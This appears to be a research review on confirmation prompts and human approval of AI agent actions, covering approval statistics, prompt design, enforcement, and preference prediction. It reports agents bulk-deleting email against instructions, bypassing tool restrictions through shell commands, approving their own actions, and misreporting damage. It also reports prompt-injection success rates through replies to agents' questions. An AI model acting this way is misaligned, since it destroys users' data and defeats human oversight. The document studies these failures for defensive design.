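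We can learn more from an approval rate if we know what share of requests were bad. For example, if 5 per cent of requests were bad and users approved 97 per cent of all requests, they must have approved at least two in five of the bad ones. But nobody has published that share for ordinary use. The overreach benchmarks described earlier do not provide it either, because they count whole runs instead of single prompts.

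The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer objectionable actions. Auto mode became available during this period, so the people who still answered prompts by hand in August may have differed from those who did so in March.

Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users of the same product can therefore stop and disagree, but they aren't necessarily better at spotting danger in plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design or forgot to mention a requirement, and a several-paragraph plan gives them more to disagree with than a one-line command.

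### How rarity lowers detection

People may miss a larger share of dangerous actions simply because those actions are rare. One reason is that rarer actions take longer to find. If a user needs 30 seconds to check a prompt and 1 in 100 is dangerous, finding each dangerous action takes 50 minutes of checking on average. At 1 in 1,000, it takes more than eight hours.

Rarity also changes how suspicious a request has to look before it makes sense to reject it. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of how people distinguish a signal from noise, makes this precise. As in the earlier rule for asking, let p be the chance that an action is unwanted, L the loss if it goes ahead, and B the benefit of a wanted action. If x is everything the user notices about the request, they should reject it when

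P(x | unwanted) / P(x | wanted) > [(1 − p) / p] · (B / L).

The ratio on the left side measures how much more likely the evidence is if the action is unwanted than if it is wanted. Suppose first that B and L are equal. The user should then reject whenever the ratio is above 1 if half of all actions are unwanted, or above 99 if 1 per cent are.

Suppose the suspiciousness of wanted and unwanted actions follows a bell curve for each, and unwanted actions look two standard deviations more suspicious on average. A user who rejects an action only when it is more likely to be unwanted than wanted catches 84 per cent of unwanted actions when half of all actions are unwanted, but only about 10 per cent when 1 per cent are. The user can tell the two kinds apart equally well in both cases, but catches fewer unwanted actions in the second because they are more reluctant to reject.

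That reluctance is a mistake when a bad action would do serious harm. If L is 100 times B, the best threshold at 1 per cent falls back to about 1, and the user again catches 84 per cent of bad actions. But they would also reject 16 per cent of harmless actions, and each rejection would delay the agent. Users experience such delays many times a day and may never have experienced the large loss, so they may act as though L were much smaller than it is.

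The experiments described above do not isolate this effect. In Vance and colleagues' app store, more than a third of the warnings were for risky apps, and students initially rejected 87 per cent of those apps. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session and caught it far less often. The gap is in the expected direction, but the students, unlike the testers, also knew what to look for.

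### What practitioners say about their own attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle an agent's permission requests. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 people working in five countries, most of whom used Claude Code. They then based a survey on the answers, and 115 practitioners completed it. The questions about permissions went to the 107 who had noticed permission requests or were not sure whether they had.

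Of those 107 respondents, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, 31.8 per cent said they checked the file named in them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. Respondents could choose several answers. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a separate question, 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, so some of the people who considered themselves attentive did not say they read requests carefully.

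People may well overestimate how carefully they review prompts, but comparing the 47.7 per cent with the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study does not establish this. The two studies involved different people, and a careful reader can still fail to recognise a dangerous command. Self-reports are also not always inflated. In Felt and colleagues' research, the share of survey respondents who said they had looked at permissions almost exactly matched the share who did so in the laboratory. Respondents were asked about their most recent installation, which leaves less room for flattering generalisations than a question about what they usually do.

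Salerno and colleagues also asked people what makes them look more closely at a request. The most common answer, given by 76.6 per cent, was that the agent wanted to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges. Unexpected requests came next, at 63.6 per cent, and 30.8 per cent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Interviewees said they paid less attention when requests were familiar or too numerous, when a deadline was close, or when the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Three interviewees mentioned the sandbox, which is another reason to think Anthropic's testers were less careful in their test environment than they would have been elsewhere.

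Most of these habits are sensible, since they direct attention to actions that could do the most harm, but they don't guard against careless approval of read requests. Almost all respondents (98.1 per cent) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, yet 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent sensitive data. Someone who quickly approves a request to read a file can break their own rule if they don't notice that the file contains passwords.

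Rejecting a request does not always stop what the user objected to. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but continued the task, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that an agent may legitimately find another way to finish a task. They suggest that users should be able to specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach.

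They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may approve out of habit or under pressure to deliver. Their evidence is self-reported, so memory and pride affect it, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to volunteer. The interviews still help explain why someone approves a request without reading it, which Anthropic's figures cannot.

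### Interruptions, lost time and switched-off prompts

Prompts take time and effort even when there is nothing dangerous to miss. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a faster tool. Another read each request before answering it and found this exhausting. If an agent produces 200 prompts in a day and the user spends 30 seconds on each, careful review takes an hour and 40 minutes. This excludes the time the user needs to return to other work after each interruption and the time the agent waits for an answer while the user is away.

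Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Some of the increase may come from time saved on prompts. But those users may already have been more productive or given their agents more work, and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of their quality.

Users can avoid these problems by turning the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. It also reports that 62 per cent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The second figure is a weaker measure of risk because it combines people who removed every prompt with people who may have turned off prompts for a single harmless command. Many users have also written broad standing rules that have nearly the same effect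 as skipping prompts.

An assessment of a design with frequent prompts should include the sessions in which users have turned the prompts off. If users catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions when they see prompts, but a quarter of sessions show none, they catch only 10.2 per cent overall, assuming dangerous actions are equally common in both kinds of session. A design with fewer prompts could catch more dangerous actions overall, even if it left some risky actions unreviewed, provided that it led enough people to keep the prompts on.

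*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the agent had automatic approval, often through a setting called "YOLO mode" that allows every action without a prompt. Users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how often automatic approval leads to damage. If the users had left prompts on and caught dangerous actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would have prevented about 11 of the 80 cases.

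## What should a confirmation prompt show, and how much should it cover?

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review failed most often because users had turned on automatic approval, but leaving the prompts on did not always help. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so users could have read the whole prompt without knowing what they were approving. Six of these reports also involved automatic approval.

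### Target, effect, recipient and reversibility

The paper's example of a hard-to-read prompt comes from Codex. A user asked it to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo, and Codex asked permission to run a one-line script, the important part of which was `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`. To judge it, the user has to know that "-i" makes the program overwrite the file and that "../" points to a folder outside the project. A clearer prompt could describe the same action in four lines:

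- Target: the file foo, in the folder above your project.
- Effect: every "hello" becomes "replaced". One line will change.
- Recipient: nobody new, but the agent will read the matching lines afterwards.
- Reversibility: the command keeps no backup. Changing the words back would also change any "replaced" that was there before.

The third line matters more than it seems to, because an agent running on a company's servers sends what it reads to that company. For a payment or an email, the recipient may be the most important line.

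In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky recommends a similar list for companies, plus the money or data at stake. He would also let the employee ask a question or pass the decision to someone with the right authority. This would help a user who doesn't know whether a colleague still needs a branch. The article is an opinion column and reports no test of such a screen.

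For some short commands, nobody can fill in the "effect" line honestly without inspecting or running the code that the command executes. Approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the file setup.py contains. A routine build command can run a script hidden in a compromised package, and that script might read the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines).

The agent could describe a command's effect, but it may have no more information than the user. In one report, an agent wrote that no problems had occurred right after it erased a file. An injected instruction could also lead the agent to describe a harmful command as harmless. The description is therefore more reliable if it comes from software that observes the effect directly.

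### Running the command before asking about it

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes letting many commands run first and asking the user about their effects later. Its system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the disk.

1. The agent runs a command without a prompt. YoloFS keeps any changes in a holding area and leaves the real files as they were.
2. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files it created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, it can return to the state before the command.
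3. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them, discard them or leave them waiting.
4. Holding back changes cannot protect a secret that the agent has already read. When a command tries to open a file that requires permission, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user first, naming the file and the operation.

The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the damage as part of the task, as when a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original. The real files were still intact in those cases because the changes had not been applied, pending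 the user's decision.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed user input an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and completed almost all the tasks either way. Codex also averaged 0.4, because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks the user only when a command has to run outside it.

In these tests, a program answered the prompts instead of a person, and it allowed the action whenever it could. The results therefore show how many decisions users would face but not how well they would make them. This is a serious gap in the three cases that depended on the user, who would have to notice one missing folder in the list of changes after the agent had treated its disappearance as normal. The test projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, and the list for a real project could be much longer.

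The method also works only for actions that software can hold back. An agent can leave an email as a draft until the user has read it, but it can't try out a bank transfer and show the user what happened.

### Approving a plan, an action or a batch

In the YoloFS review, the user judges many changes at once. Other systems have the user judge either the whole plan beforehand or one action at a time.

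| What the user approves | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Before work starts | The agent has not yet seen the pages, prices or files it will act on |
| A single action | Just before it happens | Frequent interruptions, and little sight of where the action leads |
| A batch | Once the agent has prepared several actions | One bad item is easy to miss among many good ones |

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) combines the first two. It describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files. The process begins with "co-planning", in which the lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan in plain English. The user can edit the plan directly, change it by sending a message, or accept it. Work starts only after the user accepts, and the user must also approve any new plan the lead agent later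 decides it needs.

Correcting a plan takes less effort than correcting hours of work, and it lets users add what only they know. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's site sells it officially.

The system also has action guards, which decide when to ask the user about a single action. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user gets a prompt. Scrolling never is, so it goes ahead without one. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model decides for each click whether the user needs to approve it.

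Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with and without a simulated user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Alone, the system answered 30.3 per cent correctly. With a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each question, it answered 51.9 per cent correctly, although it asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. Part of the improvement came from the simulated user supplying the final answer, which it did in 18 per cent of tasks. The experiment supports having agents ask for help when they are stuck. It is weak evidence about safety, because success meant a correct answer and the simulated user was a language model, which does not tire of repeated requests as a person might.

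They also watched 12 people use the system for an hour with three tasks running at once, including a pizza order. Participants liked having a plan to edit and often used it to add preferences. Six thought the agent did not need approval to put something in a shopping basket, but several wanted it to ask before making payments. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust the result anyway.

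The last case shows a limit of plan approval. A plan to "find the ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent then uses the aquarium's own site or another site. In three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, the median plan had only two steps, and an agent could take several actions within each step and change its approach without consulting the user. The researchers often found the agent doing more than the step's description implied.

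A more detailed plan would narrow this gap but not close it, and users would have more to read. A traveller who approves "book a Friday flight to Lisbon" has not said whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable, and may not have an opinion until they see the difference in price. The agent may also encounter an injected instruction on a page it opens only after the user has accepted the plan. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single actions, so plan approval seems to be a good time to settle what the user wants, but it is a poor time to approve an irreversible step whose details are still unknown.

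Batches have a different advantage. Suppose that each action has a 1 per cent chance of being unwanted and the agent presents 20 of them together. The chance that the batch contains at least one unwanted action is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Almost one prompt in five now contains something wrong, instead of one in a hundred, so the user has less reason to conclude that checking is a waste of time. But they have to find the bad item among 20 lines, and if they can only approve or reject the whole list, rejecting one bad item means rejecting up to 19 good ones. A tick box beside each line would let them reject items individually. The user in the earlier example could then delete nine old branches and keep the other five.

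Batching confirmation requests works best when the actions are similar and can wait. A request to delete a database, for example, should have its own prompt rather than appear in a list of folder renames.

### Limiting an approval to what the user saw

An approval can go wrong even after a careful review. Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery after checking the supplier, the quantity and the maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the delivery address. If the system treats her approval as permission to continue with the revised order, she has authorised an order she never saw.

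Binding an approval means tying it to the action on the screen. Let the approval record the action a, its details x, the time t₀ at which the user gave it, and a lifetime d. When the agent tries to carry out an action a′ with details x′ at time t, the system allows it only if

a′ = a, x′ = x and t − t₀ ≤ d,

and only if the agent has not already used the approval. Otherwise the approval lapses and the user gets a new prompt.

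The details an approval covers have to include everything that determines the action's effect. For `python3 setup.py`, the text of the command is not enough, because someone could edit `setup.py` between the approval and the run. The system would also need to record the file's contents or a digital fingerprint of them.

Exact matching can produce pointless prompts. If the fare rises from €80 to €81 while the traveller is reading, few people would want to be asked again. The prompt can instead state a limit, such as "up to €90, this airline, Friday only", and the approval covers exactly that range. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a research system, Conleash, that reuses an approval only within set boundaries for the tool and its inputs.

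The Codex prompt about the file foo offered much looser reuse. One of the answers was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". A user who picked it to approve a one-word edit would also approve later edits with the same program to files not named in the prompt.

Making approvals expire protects against changes that the details of the action do not capture. For example, a colleague may start using an old branch an hour after the user agreed to delete it, though the delete command is still the same. Tsipursky suggests five minutes as an example of a suitable lifetime. This adds no extra prompts when the agent acts at once, but a user who approves a three-hour plan will need a separate prompt for the payment at the end of it.

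### Enforcing the approval outside the model

None of this works if the agent can skip the prompt. On 23 February 2026, Willison (2026) reproduced a post by Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". Yue had told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk. Her screenshots show one command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working on.

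Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her explanation. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more, and the agent lost her instruction.

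When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent gave a different account, saying that it did and had violated it. A model's apology is weak evidence of what was in its context an hour earlier, so Yue's explanation may well be right. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found both problems in other cases. Compaction had removed the user's instruction in 28 of its reports, and the agent had ignored an instruction in 38. A more obedient model would help only when the instruction was still in its context.

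The agent also told Yue that it had saved her rule to its memory file as a "hard rule". Saving the rule makes it harder to lose, but it still works only if the model follows it. Yan concludes more generally that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person who intervenes after the agent has started may be too late.

An enforced boundary is a program that the agent's actions have to pass through. Yan built one as a proxy that receives every tool call the agent makes and forwards it, blocks it or asks the user. A proxy that held every deletion until Yue clicked "approve" would have stopped the first one, whatever was in the model's memory.

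But the confirmation prompt would have to cover every route to the mail. OpenClaw was running typed commands, and a guard on a mail tool does not stop a command that reaches the same account through the shell. In 77 of the 290 reports of file misuse, agents got around a restriction in this way, for example by using a shell command to read a file that their reading tool was not allowed to open. YoloFS avoids the problem by checking access to the file itself instead of the command. The equivalent for email is to connect the agent to the account without permission to delete.

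The agent also has to be unable to press the approve button itself. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 24 adversarial scenarios, and none succeeded with its normal protections. Those protections include a sandbox and a separate browser as well as confirmation prompts, so the result does not show how much the prompts contributed. When the researchers switched the protections off, they got the agent to log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions. An approval should therefore count only if it comes from outside the agent's environment. YoloFS refuses any decision that comes from the agent's side, and it denies access if the user does not answer in time.

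### Designs that hold the user's attention

A system can perfectly bind and enforce an approval that the user gave without looking at the prompt. Two obvious remedies are to vary how the prompt looks and to require more than a click to approve.

The evidence for varying a prompt's appearance is fairly good. In Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment, students whose warnings kept changing were rejecting 76 per cent of risky apps by the end, compared with 55 per cent for students whose warnings stayed the same. For the earlier €500 payment with a 2 per cent chance of being unwanted, those rates would give a prompt that costs €2 a net value of €5.60 if its appearance varied and €3.50 if it did not.

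But three weeks with a few warnings a day can't show whether the advantage would last through months of work with an agent that asks 50 times a day. Random variation also means users can't tell from a prompt's appearance what kind of request it is. People who get used to one message pay less attention to others that resemble it, so it may be better to give deletions, payments and disclosures each a distinct look that routine requests don't share.

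The evidence for requiring a deliberate act is weaker. Firefox's three-click identity warning stopped more people than Chrome's one-click version, but the warnings also differed in other ways.

The rule for asking can also account for extra effort. Suppose that typing a confirmation takes time and attention worth another €1 to the user. In the payment example, each percentage point added to the catch rate saves 0.02 × 0.01 × 500 = €0.10, so typing has to raise the catch rate by at least ten points to be worthwhile. If the chance of an unwanted payment is only 0.1 per cent, even raising the catch rate from 0 to 100 per cent would save just €0.50. A deliberate act therefore makes sense only for actions that are unusually likely to be wrong or unusually harmful.

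How the user confirms probably matters as well. Typing "yes" can become a habit as easily as clicking. Typing the payee's name, or the number of branches the agent will delete, at least requires the user to look at the part of the prompt that could be wrong. Rejecting should stay easy, since people correct a machine less often when correcting it takes more work.

### Checking where an answer came from

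Many of an agent's questions, such as which Joe to pay or which Friday to book, need a written answer instead of a click. The agent then reads that answer and acts on it.

*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking for missing details makes agents easier to manipulate. Its benchmark has 728 scenarios, each of which pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. Each scenario has one version with a complete request and another that leaves out a necessary detail, such as a recipient or a date, so that the agent has to ask for it. The researchers compared how often attacks succeeded when instructions were injected into an ordinary tool's results and when they were injected into the response to the agent's question.

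| Model | Success through an ordinary tool | Success through the response to a question |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both cases, so the weakness is not inevitable. When an attack succeeded, the agent often completed the user's task too, so the user would have little reason to suspect anything.

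The columns differ both in whether the agent has asked a question and in how the text reaches it. When Sehwag and colleagues used the ordinary tool in both versions, asking had a small, mixed effect. The two Gemini models became slightly more vulnerable, GPT-5.4 hardly changed, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models became less vulnerable. The danger seems to come mostly from how far an agent trusts something that looks like the answer it requested. This does not mean that agents should guess instead of asking.

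Filtering suspicious passages cut the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 35.7 per cent to 27.0 per cent, and restricting the tools available for the next step cut it to 23.9 per cent. Neither defence establishes who wrote the response.

Authenticating the reply is the natural next step, though these results do not measure how much it would help. The software around the model, rather than the model itself, would check that an answer came from the signed-in user and label everything else as outside content. It could also pass on only the kind of answer the agent requested. If the agent asks for a date, for example, the user could pick one from a calendar, and no other text would reach the model. This restriction is useful even when the reply is genuine, because a user may paste in part of an email that someone else wrote. It is harder to apply to open questions, such as what kind of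 restaurant the user would like.

The agent should also treat an authentic answer as settling only the question it asked. A traveller who replies "the 14th" has chosen a date, but the agent still needs approval for the fare.

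## Can an agent learn one user's preferences and decide accordingly?

If people approve prompts without reading them, an agent that could predict what they want might protect them better. Researchers tried to predict users' preferences on phones before AI agents existed. According to *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025), early assistants for app permissions grouped people who made similar choices and used each group's privacy profile to help set permissions for individual users. Later assistants predicted each choice from its context, such as the device, the app and the type of permission.

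Prediction is harder for agents than for older assistants because agents handle many more kinds of data. Wu and colleagues note that well-known work on older assistants covered only 15 kinds, while their own scenarios involved 142. Developers would have to retrain a conventional predictor whenever a new kind of data appeared, but a language model can assess a request unlike any it has seen. Newer systems therefore use language models to predict from past decisions, interpret a user's written preferences, or infer what an earlier decision implies.

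The earlier passport example shows how these methods differ. A reservation site asked for the traveller's passport number, which it should not need for a domestic flight. Suppose the traveller let an airline have the number last month for a flight to New York.

### Predicting from past decisions

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about tasks such as booking travel or preparing a tax return. For each piece of data a task involved, they chose "always share", "share but ask me next time", "don't share but ask me next time" or "never share".

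The researchers then built a predictor that combines collaborative filtering with in-context learning. Collaborative filtering, which many shopping sites use for recommendations, predicts a person's choices from those of people who have chosen similarly. In-context learning means putting examples in a language model's prompt instead of retraining it.

1. The collaborative filter represents each user and each request as a list of numbers. It adjusts these lists so that users with similar answers end up with similar lists.
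2. It multiplies the user's list by the request's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A high score predicts that the user would share the data.
3. The system keeps only the filter's most reliable predictions, which cover 35 per cent of requests. Including the rest made the final predictions worse.
4. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives these predictions together with the user's own past decisions, age group, education, gender, experience with AI and views on privacy. It answers "allow" or "deny" and rates its confidence.

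For the passport request, the language model's prompt would include last month's approval. Participants disagreed more about passport documents than about most other data, so the filter might have no reliable prediction to add. Suppose the model predicts "allow" with a confidence of 0.8. If the system acts on every prediction, it gives the site the passport number. If it requires a confidence of 0.91, the strict threshold that Wu and colleagues tested, it asks the traveller first.

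The predictor was right 85.1 per cent of the time when it decided every request. Without any past decisions it was right 66.9 per cent of the time, and answers to one to four earlier queries added 10.8 percentage points. Approving every request would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were approvals. But the predictor was safer than that even without past decisions, since it wrongly granted about 31 per cent of the requests that users had refused, rather than all of them.

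With the full history, 92.8 per cent of the predictor's approvals were correct, so the user would have refused about 7 of every 100 requests it granted. These wrong approvals made up about 5 of every 100 requests overall. At the strict threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but the predictor decided only 25.9 per cent of requests. Out of 100 requests, the user would still have to answer 74, and the predictor would get one or two of the other 26 wrong. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better at its own strict setting, with 95.8 per cent accuracy on 27.3 per cent of requests, but it cannot make predictions for kinds of data that are new to it.

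Whether 7 wrong approvals in 100 are acceptable depends on the harm they do. Under the earlier rule for asking, a €2 prompt to a user who always answers correctly is worth showing if a wrong disclosure would cost more than about €28. If the user catches only 13.6 per cent of unwanted requests, that threshold rises to about €204. Automatic approval may therefore be sensible for disclosing a film preference but not a passport number.

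The 85.1 per cent also comes from relatively easy cases. Wu and colleagues tested the predictor only on "always share" and "never share" answers, which made up about 45 per cent of the total. In the other 55 per cent, participants had asked the assistant to consult them again. Wu and colleagues also say that, apart from two early analyses, they considered only data the task needed. If this applies to the prediction test, the result does not show how the predictor would handle an unnecessary request, such as the one for the passport number.

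Accuracy varied with the type of data and the user. It was 100 per cent for fitness goals but 59.1 per cent for payment details, where the predictor refused most of the requests that users would have allowed. Accuracy averaged 69.7 per cent for the fifth of users it predicted worst. The predictor was right only 49 per cent of the time for one user, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

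### How far a profile goes without a history

An agent has no past decisions to learn from when a user is new, and a short questionnaire is unlikely to be a good substitute. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine recent language models could predict the answers 1,000 people had given in five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The models saw each person's general privacy attitudes and experience with AI, and in some cases their demographic details, but none of their earlier data-sharing decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4 per cent of answers correctly. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this is better than guessing but far too unreliable for an agent that shares data. Larger models and more reasoning brought negligible gains.

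Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, try to get more from a profile by using the fact that some permissions depend on others. An agent cannot place an order, for example, without access to the user's card. Their method estimates qⱼ, the chance that the user would allow action j if they had already allowed everything it depends on. It then calculates the overall chance as

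pⱼ = qⱼ × the product of pₖ for each action k on which j directly depends.

If a user has a 60 per cent chance of allowing access to the card, and a 50 per cent chance of then allowing the order, the chance that they would allow both is 30 per cent. The method therefore never predicts that a user would allow an order but refuse the card access it needs.

This makes the predictions consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Cui and colleagues tested the method on 51 of Wu and colleagues' participants, using only their profiles and counting every answer except "always share" as a no. Given one request that got a yes and one that got a no, the method would rank the yes higher about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A profile may help an agent choose its first few questions, but the evidence does not support using one to grant access to anything sensitive.

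### Interpreting a written statement

Users can also describe their preferences in their own words. The model then has to interpret the description for each request, unlike a rule that software enforces exactly. Safety Sentry, the guard model described earlier, accepts a similar note about the user.

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested whether a model could apply a user's preferences to phone permissions. They asked 307 people in the United Kingdom and the United States four questions about their attitude to sharing information, which most finished in under ten minutes. The participants then made 14,682 decisions about whether well-known apps should have access to things such as their location, contacts and camera. A model received each person's statement of their attitude and the same description of each request that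 the person had seen, and returned a decision with a reason.

Suppose the traveller had written "I share what a task needs, but I'm careful with identity documents". A model could combine this with its general knowledge that domestic flights don't usually require a passport number, and refuse to send it. It would not need any record of the traveller's past decisions, and could explain its refusal to the traveller. But if the traveller had written that they would rather have everything work than worry about their data, the model might send the number.

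Without any statement, the six models tested matched the majority's choice in 75 to 86 per cent of the 111 tasks. They agreed much less often with people whose views differed from the majority's, and one model matched one user's decisions only 27 per cent of the time. Adding the statements raised GPT-4o's average agreement with individual users from 66.5 to 70.4 per cent, and Mistral's from 67.4 to 69.9 per cent.

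The average changes were small, but the effect varied widely between users. With GPT-4o, agreement rose by 55 points for one user and fell by 33 points for another. Mistral's lowest agreement with any user fell from 27 to 17 per cent when it was given the statements. Groschupp and colleagues read the statements of the 20 people with the largest changes and found that those whose agreement rose tended to have strong views and act on them. Some of those whose agreement fell had described themselves as permissive but refused most requests, or the reverse.

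An agreement rate of 70 per cent looks less poor given that people's own choices are inconsistent. Some participants also reported which permissions they had actually granted on their phones, and in the study they allowed only 77 per cent of those. The comparison is rough, because it covers only permissions they had granted and someone may regret an old setting, but it suggests that no predictor could match every answer.

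Groschupp and colleagues also looked for a setting in which the model would leave uncertain cases to the user. With the strictest threshold for approvals and a loose one for refusals, GPT-4o decided 64.3 per cent of requests and never approved one the user had refused. However, 30 per cent of its decisions were refusals of requests the user had allowed.

Under the strict setting, the personalised model seems to have avoided wrong approvals by approving almost nothing. Participants refused about 56 per cent of requests. Without thresholds, the model approved 10.4 per cent of requests against the user's decision and refused 19.2 per cent against it, so it refused about 65 per cent in total (56 − 10.4 + 19.2). That is almost exactly the share it decided under the strict setting. If those decisions were nearly all refusals, users would still have had to answer nearly every request they wanted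 to approve.

### Deriving a decision from an earlier one

A user who has allowed a bank to have their full US social security number would presumably let the same bank have part of it for the same purpose. Flemings and colleagues call this relationship entailment, because the earlier decision implies the later one. Their system, ARIEL, decides a request only when it finds an earlier decision that implies the answer, and otherwise asks the user.

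ARIEL describes each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity and treats the purpose of the transfer as one of the transfer's terms. It then proceeds in three steps.

1. A language model studies the user's past decisions and ranks the possible values of each parameter except the person the information is about, who is always the user. For example, it ranks data from least to most sensitive and recipients from most to least trusted. Where the user's decisions don't settle the order, it relies on general norms.
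2. When a new request arrives, ARIEL selects past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter. The model finds the place of both values in the ranking.
3. A fixed rule compares them. If the user allowed the earlier request and the new one ranks no higher in risk, that is a vote to allow. If the user refused the earlier request and the new one ranks at least as high, that is a vote to refuse. The majority wins, and ARIEL asks the user if there are no votes or a tie.

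Suppose the ranking places airlines above the reservation site in trust, and the site above a little-known travel agency. The outcome of the passport request then depends on the traveller's earlier decisions.

| Earlier decision about the passport number | Result for the reservation site |
|---|---|
| Allowed an airline to have it for booking a flight | Ask, because the site is less trusted |
| Refused to let an airline have it for booking a flight | Refuse, because the site is less trusted |
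| Allowed the little-known agency to have it for booking a flight | Allow, because the site is more trusted |
| Allowed an airline to have it for a flight abroad | Ask, because both the recipient and the purpose differ |

The last row is the traveller's actual history, so ARIEL would ask the user. The user can trace each decision to the earlier one behind it, which is difficult with a language model that outputs only an answer.

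Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two surveys, one about voice assistants at home and one about student records. For each participant, ARIEL received 60 past decisions and judged 10 new requests. The researchers report F1 scores for the requests that users considered appropriate. F1 combines the share of the system's approvals that were right with the share of appropriate requests it approved, and a perfect score is 100 per cent. Both methods in the comparison below use GPT-5 and the same past decisions.

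| | Voice assistants | Student records |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting, all requests | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| Plain prompting, only requests that ARIEL decided | 85.7% | 82.0% |
| ARIEL, the same requests | 87.4% | 84.8% |
| Share of requests that ARIEL decided | 76% | 53% |

In the paper's main result, ARIEL reduced the F1 error by up to 40.6 per cent compared with plain prompting that was allowed to answer "undetermined". Most of that advantage comes from selecting the right requests to leave to the user. On the requests ARIEL decided, plain prompting with GPT-5 came within three points of it, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gap on the voice-assistant data was at most 0.2 points. This selection is still valuable, because GPT-5 answered "undetermined" for only 2 per cent of the student-record requests when it was allowed to.

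The rule can also approve too much, because it treats less sensitive data as automatically more acceptable to share. If a user lets an airline have their passport number for a booking, the rule would also approve sharing their music preferences for the same booking, which are less sensitive. But the airline needs the passport number and has no use for the music preferences. Contextual integrity does not assume that less sensitive data is more acceptable to share.

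### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

All these methods score well when their output matches what a user said or did, but the user might want something different on reflection. Economists call preferences inferred from people's choices "revealed" and preferences people report "stated". A third kind, a considered preference, is what a person would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think.

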